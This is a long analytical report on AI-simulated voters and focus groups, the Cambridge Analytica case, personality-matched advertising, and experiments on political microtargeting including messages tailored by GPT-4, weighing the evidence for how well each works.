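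Verasight compared its forecast with the election results, while the Amsterdam team compared its forecast with polls, which may have been off. If the polls understated Democrats in the House races by as much as they did in the Senate races Verasight studied, the Amsterdam forecast was about 6 points too Democratic instead of 10. Either way, Verasight's simulation leaned towards Republicans and the Amsterdam team's leaned towards Democrats, so a campaign can't correct a simulated poll by subtracting a standard partisan bias.

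### Predicting a vote is not testing an advertisement

An election forecast predicts the level of support, while an ad test predicts how much an ad changes it. A model can get the level wrong and still predict the change correctly, so Verasight's result does not prove that simulated ad tests fail. Aaru's close forecast in New York, even if it was due entirely to skill, would not be evidence that its ad tests work.

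Training a model on election results may not help it much in predicting the effects of advertisements. A vote count records what people did after weeks of advertisements, debates and news from both sides, and it can't show which of these changed anyone's mind. A model needs data from experiments to learn that. Click records can be used if a website assigns its advertisements at random, but a click on an advertisement doesn't show that it changed how someone voted.

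There seems to be no public test of whether Aaru or MiroFish can identify the campaign advertisements that persuade voters. Aaru says it compares the direction and size of predicted changes with those of observed changes whenever it has evidence from an intervention. This is the right kind of test, but Aaru's description of its method includes no results from it. Koh told Le that a large consumer-goods company had compared audiences chosen by Aaru with those chosen by its usual method. Koh said Aaru's audiences cost slightly more to reach on Meta and TikTok but were "four times more impactful". Koh gave no supporting figures, and the claim is about choosing an audience for a product advertisement, not choosing a political message.

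The best evidence for simulated ad testing comes from other models. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 ranked the average effects of messages fairly well but overestimated their size. A vendor could run a similar test on campaign advertisements without revealing how its system works. It would publish its predictions for, say, 20 advertisements, and an independent researcher would then show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters. A campaign that plans to target groups would need the same test of how well the system predicts differences in effect between groups.

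### When a party may use a simulated focus group

A focus group, usually six to ten people discussing a topic, takes weeks to organise, while a simulated one is ready within hours. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers parties rules for deciding when the simulated version is good enough. The rules depend on what the party wants to learn, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how closely the simulation is tied to data on real voters.

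| What the party is doing | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas internally | Shortlisting slogans | Personas that exist only in a prompt, or simulated voters built from real data |
| Making a limited, reversible decision | Allocating staff | Simulated voters built from real data, with a quick check on real people where possible |
| Making a high-stakes decision | Buying or targeting advertisements | A simulation corrected with answers from real people, then live focus groups or experiments before launch |
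| Learning how voters form their views together | Finding out what an issue means to them | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

The last row applies even when the stakes are low. In a real group, people interrupt, fall silent, feel embarrassed and change their minds because of who else is in the room. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable and to drift away from their assigned characters. In one experiment that Novelli and colleagues describe, models playing members of opposing political camps in a debate still followed the model's default social norms. In another, simulated discussions soon ran out of new opinions and kept repeating the same ones. Simulated groups are therefore unlikely to reveal concerns that a party hasn't thought of.

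Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary party that has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters prefer message A, but three live groups respond most strongly to message B. The party chooses B and uses the simulation again to see how an opponent might attack it. The simulated groups point to its cost, so the party rewrites the message and tests it on a final live group. The example also reveals an ambiguity in the rules. They allow simulated voters built from survey data for decisions at this level of risk, but the example treats such voters as inadequate for choosing which message to invest in.

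The guidance assumes that a simulation with more data about real people is safer to rely on, but Peng and colleagues found with digital twins that more data doesn't guarantee more accuracy. Three live groups contain at most about 30 people, who did not join at random. They can reveal that a message confuses people or sounds dishonest, but they can't reliably show which of two messages wins more votes. That takes a randomised experiment, which the guidance accepts as an alternative to live groups but doesn't require.

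Cheap simulations also make it easier for factions to repeat a test until they get the result they want. Factions already leak or quote the focus group findings that support their side of an argument. If each run of a simulation is equally likely to favour either of two policies, a faction that runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one result it likes. Novelli and colleagues therefore recommend that parties document each simulation, have different teams commission and interpret it, and bring in outside auditors when the stakes are high.

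Novelli and colleagues would forbid some uses however accurate the simulation is: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, using synthetic voters to adjust messages meant to keep people from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated groups. The first ban would be hard to apply because campaigns routinely criticise opponents to win over their voters. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nothing enforces these bans.

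### Politicians and a simulated public

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University who has studied campaign technology since 1996, argues in Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that political leaders help decide which issues the public thinks about. She is concerned that if leaders get their view of public opinion from AI and repeat it in speeches and advertisements, voters may come to believe it too. For example, a politician might stop talking about rents because a simulation predicts that few people care about them, and voters who do care could conclude that they are alone.

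Verasight's simulation understated the divides between groups and was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted. Politicians who relied on it would probably underestimate disagreement in the electorate and understand least about the people with the weakest ties to parties. Novelli and colleagues add that parties could start using simulations to choose policies by predicted popularity, instead of testing policies they had chosen for other reasons. These risks are plausible, but their effects have not yet been measured.

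Stromer-Galley doesn't think the older methods were accurate either. Human focus groups left out the poor and the rich and included too many white, middle-class and educated people. Novelli and colleagues concede that a cheap simulation may be an improvement for a party that has never done this kind of research, but they worry more about parties that have done it. If strategists use simulations at every election because simulations are faster, the strategists may lose the ability to interpret real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm, and won't be able to relearn it in the middle of a crisis.

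Practitioners disagree about how accurate a simulation has to be. Chua argued in 2024 that Aaru's system only had to match the accuracy of polls, because it would be faster and cheaper. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published on election day in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Allen Porter replies that a synthetic answer is a prediction, not a voter's answer. Porter thinks plausible answers are more dangerous than absurd ones because nobody checks them. Voters' opinions can also shift overnight after a debate, while opinions about a household product may hold steady for months.

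Porter also cites Bisbee and colleagues' finding that 48% of the relationships between people's traits and their views differed significantly when estimated from synthetic rather than human answers. Nearly a third of these, or roughly one in seven of all the relationships, pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign that relied on one of those could target the wrong group.

dbarkhuff sees synthetic polling as a supplement for races that nobody polls, such as many congressional primaries. The case for it is stronger in these races because the alternative is often guesswork. But primaries are harder to simulate than general elections, since all the candidates belong to the same party and a voter's party doesn't help predict the vote. A campaign with no human poll to check its simulation against may not discover that the simulation was wrong until the votes are counted.

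## Cambridge Analytica and advertising matched to personality

Cambridge Analytica, founded in December 2013 and part of the British SCL group, offered to profile voters by personality. It sold profiling and microtargeting to American campaigns, and worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, recount how its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company closed in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations.

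Cambridge Analytica's pitch relied on the five traits that psychologists often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found they could predict these traits from the public pages a person "liked" on Facebook. In theory, a campaign could use these predictions to send each voter an advertisement written for their personality.

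### How the company got the data

*Opinion of the Commission*, a ruling by Phillips for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, describes the operation. In 2014 SCL signed a contract with the company of Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychology researcher who already had a Facebook app. Facebook was about to stop apps from collecting data on their users' friends, but existing apps could continue for another year.

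A survey firm recruited Americans to answer questions and share their Facebook data through an app for a few dollars. Kogan used their answers and likes to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone. He applied it to their friends, who had not answered the questions, and matched the scores to voter records. The app collected data from about 250,000 to 270,000 American users and from 50 to 65 million of their friends.

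Half the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. Kogan and the company then added a promise that the app would not download names or any other identifiable information, but the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to that person's profile. The FTC ruled that this was deceptive. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by then and never answered the complaint, so the FTC decided the case on undisputed facts. Nix and Kogan settled and agreed to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. In a related case, Facebook's settlement with the FTC included a $5 billion penalty.

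### What the investigations did not establish

The breach of privacy is therefore well documented, but the claim to have swayed voters is not. The ICO (2020), Britain's data-protection regulator, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found that SCL had mostly used commercially available data and free, widely used software. SCL claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, but the regulator thought this may have been an exaggeration. The most detailed dataset the regulator listed had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people.

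SCL's models predicted the traits of people in their training data with some success, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were saying in public.

The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data went into which campaign. It found that Cambridge Analytica played no significant role in the Brexit referendum. Kogan's data covered American voters, and the company's limited work for the Leave.EU campaign consisted of analyzing a party's membership records. Simchon and colleagues nevertheless list the Vote Leave campaign among the company's clients, and Carrella and colleagues repeat reports that the company targeted referendum voters with Facebook data.

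Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), by a former member of the parliamentary committee that followed the case, calls the regulator's letter limited in scope. Its omissions include a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters from voting. In later evidence published by UK Parliament, the MP Kevin Brennan raised newer material from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, that might undermine part of the letter. The allegation about African-American voters is serious, but it concerns targeting by race, so even if true, it would not show that matching advertising to personality works.

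Even a complete record of who saw which advertisement wouldn't show whether the advertisements affected voters' behavior, because the campaigns had no control group. Nix and his companies told Kogan that their clients had given very positive feedback, but a client can't see how the same voters would have behaved without the advertisements.

### Cosmetics and crosswords

Some of the best-known evidence for matching ads to personality comes from consumer advertising. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. In two of them, they chose audiences by single likes that tend to go with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts.

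One campaign, for a British beauty retailer, reached 3.1 million users. Women who saw the advertisement designed for their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the one designed for the opposite type, or about 15 purchases per 100,000 people compared with 10. Matching made no difference to clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, people were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after seeing an advertisement matched to their openness.

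Both figures compare the right advertisement with the wrong one, not with the best single advertisement for everyone. The published counts allow that stricter comparison too. This table assumes that each personality type makes up half of the audience:

| Per 100,000 people reached | Beauty retailer, purchases | Crossword app, installs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the mismatched advertisement | 9.8 | 476 |
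| Everyone sees the matched advertisement | 15.1 | 717 |
| Everyone sees the same, better advertisement | 13.6 | 746 |

For the retailer, matching produced only 1.5 more purchases per 100,000 than the better single advertisement, a difference that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement written for people low in openness got more installs from both groups, so matching did not increase installs beyond what that advertisement alone would have achieved.

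The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. It used a fairer baseline, comparing text written for introverts with the company's standard text. The new text raised the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%. This is better evidence for tailoring, but with only one pair of texts, it is hard to tell whether the new text did better because it suited introverts or because it was better written.

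Facebook's software may also have influenced the results. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues warn in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that the platform shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, even during a comparison test. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

### Political advertisements matched to openness

Simchon and colleagues tested the idea on politics. They started with 1,552 political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK, used a language model to estimate how much each text would appeal to people high in openness, and selected ten. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated how persuasive they found each one, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then completed an openness questionnaire. The researchers calculated how badly each advertisement fitted each person:

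mismatch = |person's openness − advertisement's openness|

Both scores are in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other.

Two further studies, each with about 800 participants, used advertisements that a model had rewritten in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. When the ads were written with GPT-3, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the score by 0.01 points, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. With the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, the drop was 0.03 points and statistically significant. Both models are long obsolete, so these results don't show how well a current model could tailor ads.

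The effect of matching was less than half as large when one advertisement was rewritten in two styles, and weaker writing may not be the only reason. The original advertisements dealt with different subjects, and openness tends to go with particular political views, so some participants may have preferred the "matching" advertisements because they agreed with them. Using two versions of the same advertisement removes much of that advantage.

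Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that they add up. In their simulation of 100,000 responses, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match raised another 2,490 ratings above the midpoint of the scale, and fewer votes than that can decide an election. In slides published by CWI, a Dutch research institute, Lewandowsky compares such effects to the effect of antihistamines on sneezing and runny noses, a correlation of only 0.11.

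Campaigns want votes, but Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive people found each advertisement. People can find an advertisement persuasive because they already agreed with it. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure with a review in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. El Fraihi and colleagues, who tailored live advertisements to age and gender, found that survey ratings did not reliably predict which advertisements people engaged with.

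### Warning the audience

Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning would remove the advantage of matching advertisements to personality. They ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, all from the top or bottom 30% on openness. Each participant rated five advertisements that did not match their personality and ten that did. On five of the matching ones, a pop-up warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them, and it covered the advertisement until they closed it.

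| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not matched | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched, with warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Matched, no warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

Matched advertisements kept most of their advantage in the first two studies and more than half of it in the third, which is discouraging for laws that rely on labels. The researchers call the warning's effect practically equivalent to zero, but their test treated any reduction of up to 0.126 points as zero. That threshold is more than half of the matched advertisements' advantage in every study. The warning may therefore still have a modest benefit, and in Study 2b the reduction was statistically significant.

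The warning may also have alarmed participants less than it would have elsewhere, because they knew the researchers had learned their personality from surveys they had agreed to take. They might be more bothered by a warning that a stranger had inferred it from their browsing. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that some people took the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

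### Later replications and failures

The newer results most favourable to personality matching come from China. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write messages for people high or low in a trait, and asked participants which of two versions they found more persuasive. In the first study, with 189 participants, matching worked only for flu-vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness. One problem was that GPT-4 changed the content along with the style. It promoted a smartwatch to people low in openness by describing its health data and payment features, and to people high in openness by calling it "a timepiece of art" and saying less about what it does.

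When the researchers told the model which features every version had to mention, matching effects appeared in nearly all comparisons. In a third study with 210 participants and more topics, these effects appeared in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the groups differed by 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations.

Even so, many versions were more popular than their alternatives regardless of participants' personality. For a music festival, the whole sample preferred the message written for extraverts by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. That gap is large enough that even the less extraverted half must have favoured it on average, so an organiser would gain nothing by sending them the other version. Participants also saw both versions side by side, which makes a difference in style easier to notice than in a news feed.

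*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion from 41 studies. People's online activity predicted only about 5% of the variation in their personality, and messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. Once the researchers accounted for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of inferring a trait and tailoring a message to it was close to zero.

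*How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), another review, which combined 53 experiments, seems to contradict this. According to a summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation, it found that personalised advertisements improved attitudes and intentions. But the review covers personalisation in general, including matching advertisements to people's interests. Advertising running shoes to runners can work even if tailoring the advertisement to introverted runners does not. Attitudes and intentions are also easier to change than behaviour.

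Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages on political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### From a like to a vote

A campaign that targets people by personality has to start with an advertisement that persuades people at all, infer the personality trait correctly, and write a version that suits it. An error at any step reduces the gain from targeting.

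*Digital data and personality*, a review that includes 42 studies of computer predictions, reports an average correlation of 0.30 between predicted and measured traits. At that correlation, a campaign that splits people into a high and a low half by predicted trait would put about 40% of them in the wrong half. If the benefit of matching an ad to a person's trait grows in proportion to the trait's strength, targeting by the predicted trait gives only 30% of the benefit of targeting by the real one.

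The advertisement's own effect is small too. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, reading opposing arguments moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, as PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports. Those participants had agreed to read the arguments, while most people scroll past an advertisement, so the calculation below starts from 1 point. Apart from the 0.30, all the figures are illustrative:

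| Step | Assumption | Result, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the ordinary advertisement | 1 point | 1.00 |
| Extra effect of a perfect match | 40% of that effect | 0.40 |
| Campaign infers the trait from online data | × 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Advertisement achieves half the intended fit | × 0.50 | 0.06 |

If 10 million people see the ordinary advertisement, it wins over 100,000 of them, and matching it to personality wins over another 6,000. With the 5% figure from Perla and colleagues, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, the gain from matching is about 4,500. Even if a perfect match doubled the advertisement's effect, the gain would be only 15,000.

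Six thousand votes can decide a close election if they are all cast in the right place, but an audience of 10 million is usually spread over many contests, and some of those people won't vote. On these assumptions, the campaign could also win over 6,000 people without personality data by showing the ordinary advertisement to 6% more people.

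## The 2023 experiment on choosing a message for each group

Matching advertisements to personality starts from a theory of what introverts or worriers will like. A campaign can also work without a theory, by testing all its messages on a large sample, finding which one persuades each group most, and choosing messages for everyone else accordingly. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared this method with a strict baseline, showing everyone the single best message.

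### A pre-test and a final test

The researchers ran their survey experiments in 2022 on the online platform Lucid. The messages were about either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody). More than 23,000 people took part in the pre-test, according to MIT News' *Study*, an account from one of the universities involved. A control group received only basic information about a policy, while everyone else watched one of many video advertisements about it. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to estimate from the answers which advertisement worked best on people with particular characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values.

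More than 5,000 new people took part in the final test. A fresh sample matters because the advertisement that does best in a pre-test usually does so partly by chance, so its score there exaggerates its effect. Some participants again received only the basic information. The others saw an advertisement picked at random, the one that had done best overall in the pre-test, or the one the model predicted would work best on someone like them. The researchers also varied how many characteristics the model used, from one to four.

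Targeted advertisements were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement. Most of this advantage came from one of the two policies. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign, in which the model selected which policy each person's advertisement was about. Targeting by more than one characteristic had no detectable additional benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

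By the targeting-gain formula, targeting adds 0.7 times the effect of the best single message. If that message moves people by 3 points, targeting adds 2.1 points, for a total of 5.1.

A gain of 70% is close to the most that targeting can achieve with two equally large groups. Suppose no message backfires. If the campaign sends everyone the message that works best on one group, it gets at least half of that group's effect as its overall average. Targeting can therefore at most double the effect of the best single message. To come near that limit, messages have to work well on one group and hardly at all on the other, as in this invented example:

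| Effect, in points | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Advertisement B | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| *Each group gets its best* | *6.0* | *4.2* | *5.1* |

This pattern is plausible for a divisive subject like immigration, where an argument about fairness and one about border security may appeal to members of different parties. It is less plausible for a policy that members of all parties judge on similar grounds. With three equal groups, the limit rises to three times the effect of the best single message, so a 70% gain requires less extreme differences. The 70% figure is also a ratio of two small, uncertain effects. If the best single advertisement did badly by chance in the final test, the advantage of targeting would look larger than it is.

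### Why more traits may add nothing

Narrower groups allow a closer fit between message and recipient, but they also leave fewer pre-test participants in each group. Suppose a campaign has ten advertisements whose true effects within a group have a standard deviation of τ, and its pre-test measures each effect with a standard error of s. If the effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, the advertisement with the highest score will on average beat a randomly chosen one by this much:

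expected advantage = 1.54 × τ² ÷ √(τ² + s²)

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect pre-test has an s of zero and yields the full 1.54τ. As s grows, the campaign more often picks advertisements that tested well by chance rather than ones that are effective.

The table below assumes that 1,000 people see each advertisement and then rate a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Each trait has two values, so one trait makes two groups and four traits make sixteen. The first trait, say party, strongly affects which advertisements work, and the others have little effect.

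| Traits | People per advertisement in each group | s | τ | Advantage with a perfect pre-test | Advantage with this pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| One | 500 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
| Two | 250 | 1.90 | 1.48 | 2.28 | 1.41 |
| Four | 63 | 3.79 | 1.55 | 2.38 | 0.90 |

With this pre-test, the campaign does best when it targets by one trait. Targeting by four does worse than sending everybody the same advertisement, although every extra trait would help if measurement were perfect. The campaign may not notice the problem, because the advertisements it picks for the sixteen groups will appear to be 6.3 points better than average when they are only 0.9 points better.

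A good statistical model avoids most of this loss by sharing information between groups. If few older, religious Democrats saw an advertisement, the model can estimate their reaction mainly from those of other Democrats. Adding traits then neither hurts nor helps much, as Tappin and colleagues found. Traits also overlap. Someone's party already indicates a good deal about their ideology and moral values, so adding these may give the model little new information.

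The final test may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If a quarter of the 5,000 participants saw targeted advertisements, and half of those saw advertisements chosen by a single trait, the margin of error on the comparison would be more than 3 points on the table's scale, which is larger than any difference between the table's rows.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar design during the 2020 presidential election, with five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. The pre-test had 1,500 participants, according to the slides *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, or about 300 per advertisement across all groups. Targeting had no significant average effect on supporters of either party. Among voters aligned with neither party, it did better than a random advertisement, which is easier to beat than the best single advertisement.

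More traits can be useful in some settings. In *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, researchers used different messages to encourage shoppers to buy efficient light bulbs, and scored the energy intensity of their choices. Compared with the best single message, targeting by ten traits improved the score by 0.01, and targeting by twenty improved it by 0.04. An improvement of 0.01 can mean more than 0.5% less energy use. The right number of traits therefore depends on a campaign's data and subject.

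### What 617 campaign advertisements had in common

Targeting and testing both depend on how much advertisements differ in how well they persuade. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, measured this in an archive from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The archive covers 146 experiments in which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on about 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public-service film, then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had access to every experiment of this kind, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavorable results.

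| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the article's figure from 1.5 to 1.4. The advertisements' effects differed little in absolute terms, but their standard deviation was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in six advertisements is at least 50% better than average.

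Theories of persuasion were little help in finding these advertisements. Research assistants recorded each advertisement's tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features that academics or campaign staff consider important. The researchers then checked 39 times whether a feature predicted success consistently across elections, and only one check found that it did. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of a candidate, but they weren't consistently better at winning votes. That result is uncertain because the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

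According to the corrected figures, the main features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice within a single set of elections. But a campaign can use such a pattern only if it holds in the next election, and these patterns generally didn't.

Testing can find the better advertisements without a theory of what makes them persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues simulated the value of testing for a Senate campaign, assuming that television advertising costs $200 per vote gained, a new advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, and each test participant costs $2.50. Under these assumptions, the campaign would do best to spend about 10% to 13% of its media budget on producing and testing alternatives.

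| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

Richer campaigns gain more because they can test more advertisements and show the winner to more people. The researchers therefore expect testing to increase the influence of money in elections. A campaign can make all of these gains without sending different messages to different people.

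Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits if campaigns believe testing is worthwhile, though the other four analysed the data independently. The company's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. It also cites the top 10% of advertisements as proof that any topic can persuade. But the top 10% in any set of noisy tests includes many lucky results, so as a group those advertisements would score lower if tested again.

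### From surveys to real voters

People in a survey watch an advertisement and answer questions immediately afterwards. Outside surveys, effects are far smaller. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an average effect of 1.5 points in the 2020 surveys corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field. Their simulations assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks in the same proportion, so that the best one in a survey is also the best one on television. They know of no direct test of this assumption, and if an advertisement works well at first, its effect could still fade sooner than that of others. The assumption has some indirect support, because policy advertisements that did better in one test tended to do better again when researchers retested them after six months.

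In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on real campaigns, nine of them their own. They found that when a Republican faces a Democrat in a general election, contact from a campaign almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters. Their best estimate of its average effect on vote choice was zero. Only one published experiment in the collection covered candidates' television advertisements, so the evidence is stronger for canvassing, calls and mail. Kalla and Broockman also argue that campaigns can use experiments to find the voters who are open to persuasion. This kind of targeting selects whom to contact rather than which message to send.

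Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested whether advertisements affect groups differently, using 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. The average effects were small and varied little with the viewer's party, the sender, the tone or the timing. If advertisements for well-known presidential candidates move Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, targeting them by party would gain little. Tappin and colleagues found a larger gain from targeting, but their messages were about policies, on which many people's views are probably less settled.

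A campaign can have a small average effect because it moves different groups in opposite directions. In 2020, an $8.9 million digital advertising campaign against Donald Trump included an experiment on 2 million voters in five battleground states. The ads had no detectable average effect on turnout, but turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. Both effects were small for such a large campaign, and the difference between them was only just statistically significant.

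*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research on digital platforms focuses too much on averages and too little on the groups that campaigns target. On Wisconsin's *How Ads Suppress Voter Turnout* reports the study's main result, that people who saw vote-suppressing messages on Facebook were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who did not. Advertisers choose who sees such messages, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. The result is therefore weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would provide.

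Another experiment from 2020 removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook feeds. According to a Cato Institute summary, this did not affect their probability of voting for Trump. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed only *list-targeted* advertisements, which a campaign sends to people on a list it has uploaded. This may have slightly increased reported voting for Trump, but the researchers warn that the result could be due to chance.

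If the 70% advantage held fully in a real campaign, it would still be an increase in a very small effect. At $200 per vote, a campaign that spends $1 million on its best single advertisement gains 5,000 votes, and targeting would add 3,500. That could decide a close race, but the campaign could gain the same number by spending another $700,000 on untargeted advertising. Targeting would be cheaper only if the data, the additional advertisements and a pre-test large enough to detect differences in how the groups respond cost less than that in total.

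### Replacing the pre-test with a language model

Rand points out that a company selling products online learns quickly whether its targeting works, because it can see who buys. Political campaigns rarely know whose vote they changed, so they have to pay for surveys. At $2.50 per participant, a pre-test with 23,000 people costs about $57,500. A language model could make predictions for much less.

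For many campaigns, however, producing advertisements costs more than paying participants to test them. Producing ten advertisements at $15,000 each costs $150,000, while testing all ten on 1,000 people each costs $25,000. A model that replaces the participants saves only the $25,000. It would be more valuable if it could identify weak scripts before the campaign films them. This would help small campaigns most, since they can least afford to produce advertisements they never broadcast.

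The formula for the expected advantage also makes it possible to compare a model with a pre-test. If the model's predictions correlate at r with the true effects, the campaign's expected advantage is 1.54 × τ × r. In the table's example without targeting, a model with a correlation of 0.4 is as useful as a pre-test with about 170 people per advertisement, and a model with a correlation of 0.2 is as useful as one with fewer than 40. GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 in the *Nature* study should not be used here, because that study covered many topics. The archive is another reason for caution, because a model that has learned from past elections may predict poorly in the next one if the features of a successful advertisement change between elections.

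A tester can use a model to generate as many synthetic respondents as desired for each of the sixteen groups, which makes estimates for narrow groups less noisy. But the extra respondents don't reduce the model's bias, which tends to be largest in rare groups when models simulate opinions.

In the table's example with sixteen groups, the pre-test's scores correlate at only 0.38 with the true effects, so a model could plausibly do better. But the campaign could also use a human pre-test that groups people by party alone. To beat that, the model's predictions within each of the sixteen groups need a correlation of about 0.66 with the true effects. A model that predicted each advertisement's average effect perfectly, but no differences between groups, would already reach 0.65, so a respectable correlation within each group again doesn't prove that a model can tell which message works best for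 which group.

Tappin and colleagues chose their advertisements using human answers, and the *Nature* study compared a model's predictions with the results of past experiments. Neither measured the effect of using a model's predictions to choose advertisements. Researchers could do so by adding two strategies to Tappin and colleagues' final test. One would show everyone the advertisement that the model ranks highest overall, and the other would show each person the advertisement it ranks highest for their group. Comparing each strategy with its counterpart from the human pre-test would show whether the model can replace the participants. Comparing the two strategies with each other would show whether using the model's predictions for each group works better than showing everyone the same advertisement.

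Such an experiment would have to be large because, in the table, targeting by one trait gains about half a point over the best single advertisement. Researchers would need nearly 28,000 people per strategy to measure a difference between two strategies to within half a point. About 10,000 per strategy would be enough if they also asked participants for their views beforehand and those answers correlated at 0.8 with the later ones.

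## Experiments in which a language model tailors its own arguments

Tappin and colleagues could choose only among existing advertisements. A language model can write a new message for each recipient within seconds, so a campaign no longer has to pay for a separate version for every group. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Hackenburg and Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, was the first large test of whether such messages persuade more people.

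### GPT-4 with a voter's profile

In 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans on the survey platform Prolific for their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. A tenth of them, the control group, answered questions about a policy straight away. The rest first read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written in favour of a position on one of four issues.

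For 64% of participants, the instructions given to GPT-4 contained between one and nine of their true attributes. For 10% they contained false attributes, and for 16% they contained no personal data. The researchers call this last version the "best message", but it was just the argument GPT-4 wrote without information about the reader, and nobody had tested it against alternatives.

| Effect on support, in points | True attributes | False attributes | No personal data |
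|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| *Average, weighted by precision* | *4.8* | *3.1* | *6.2* |

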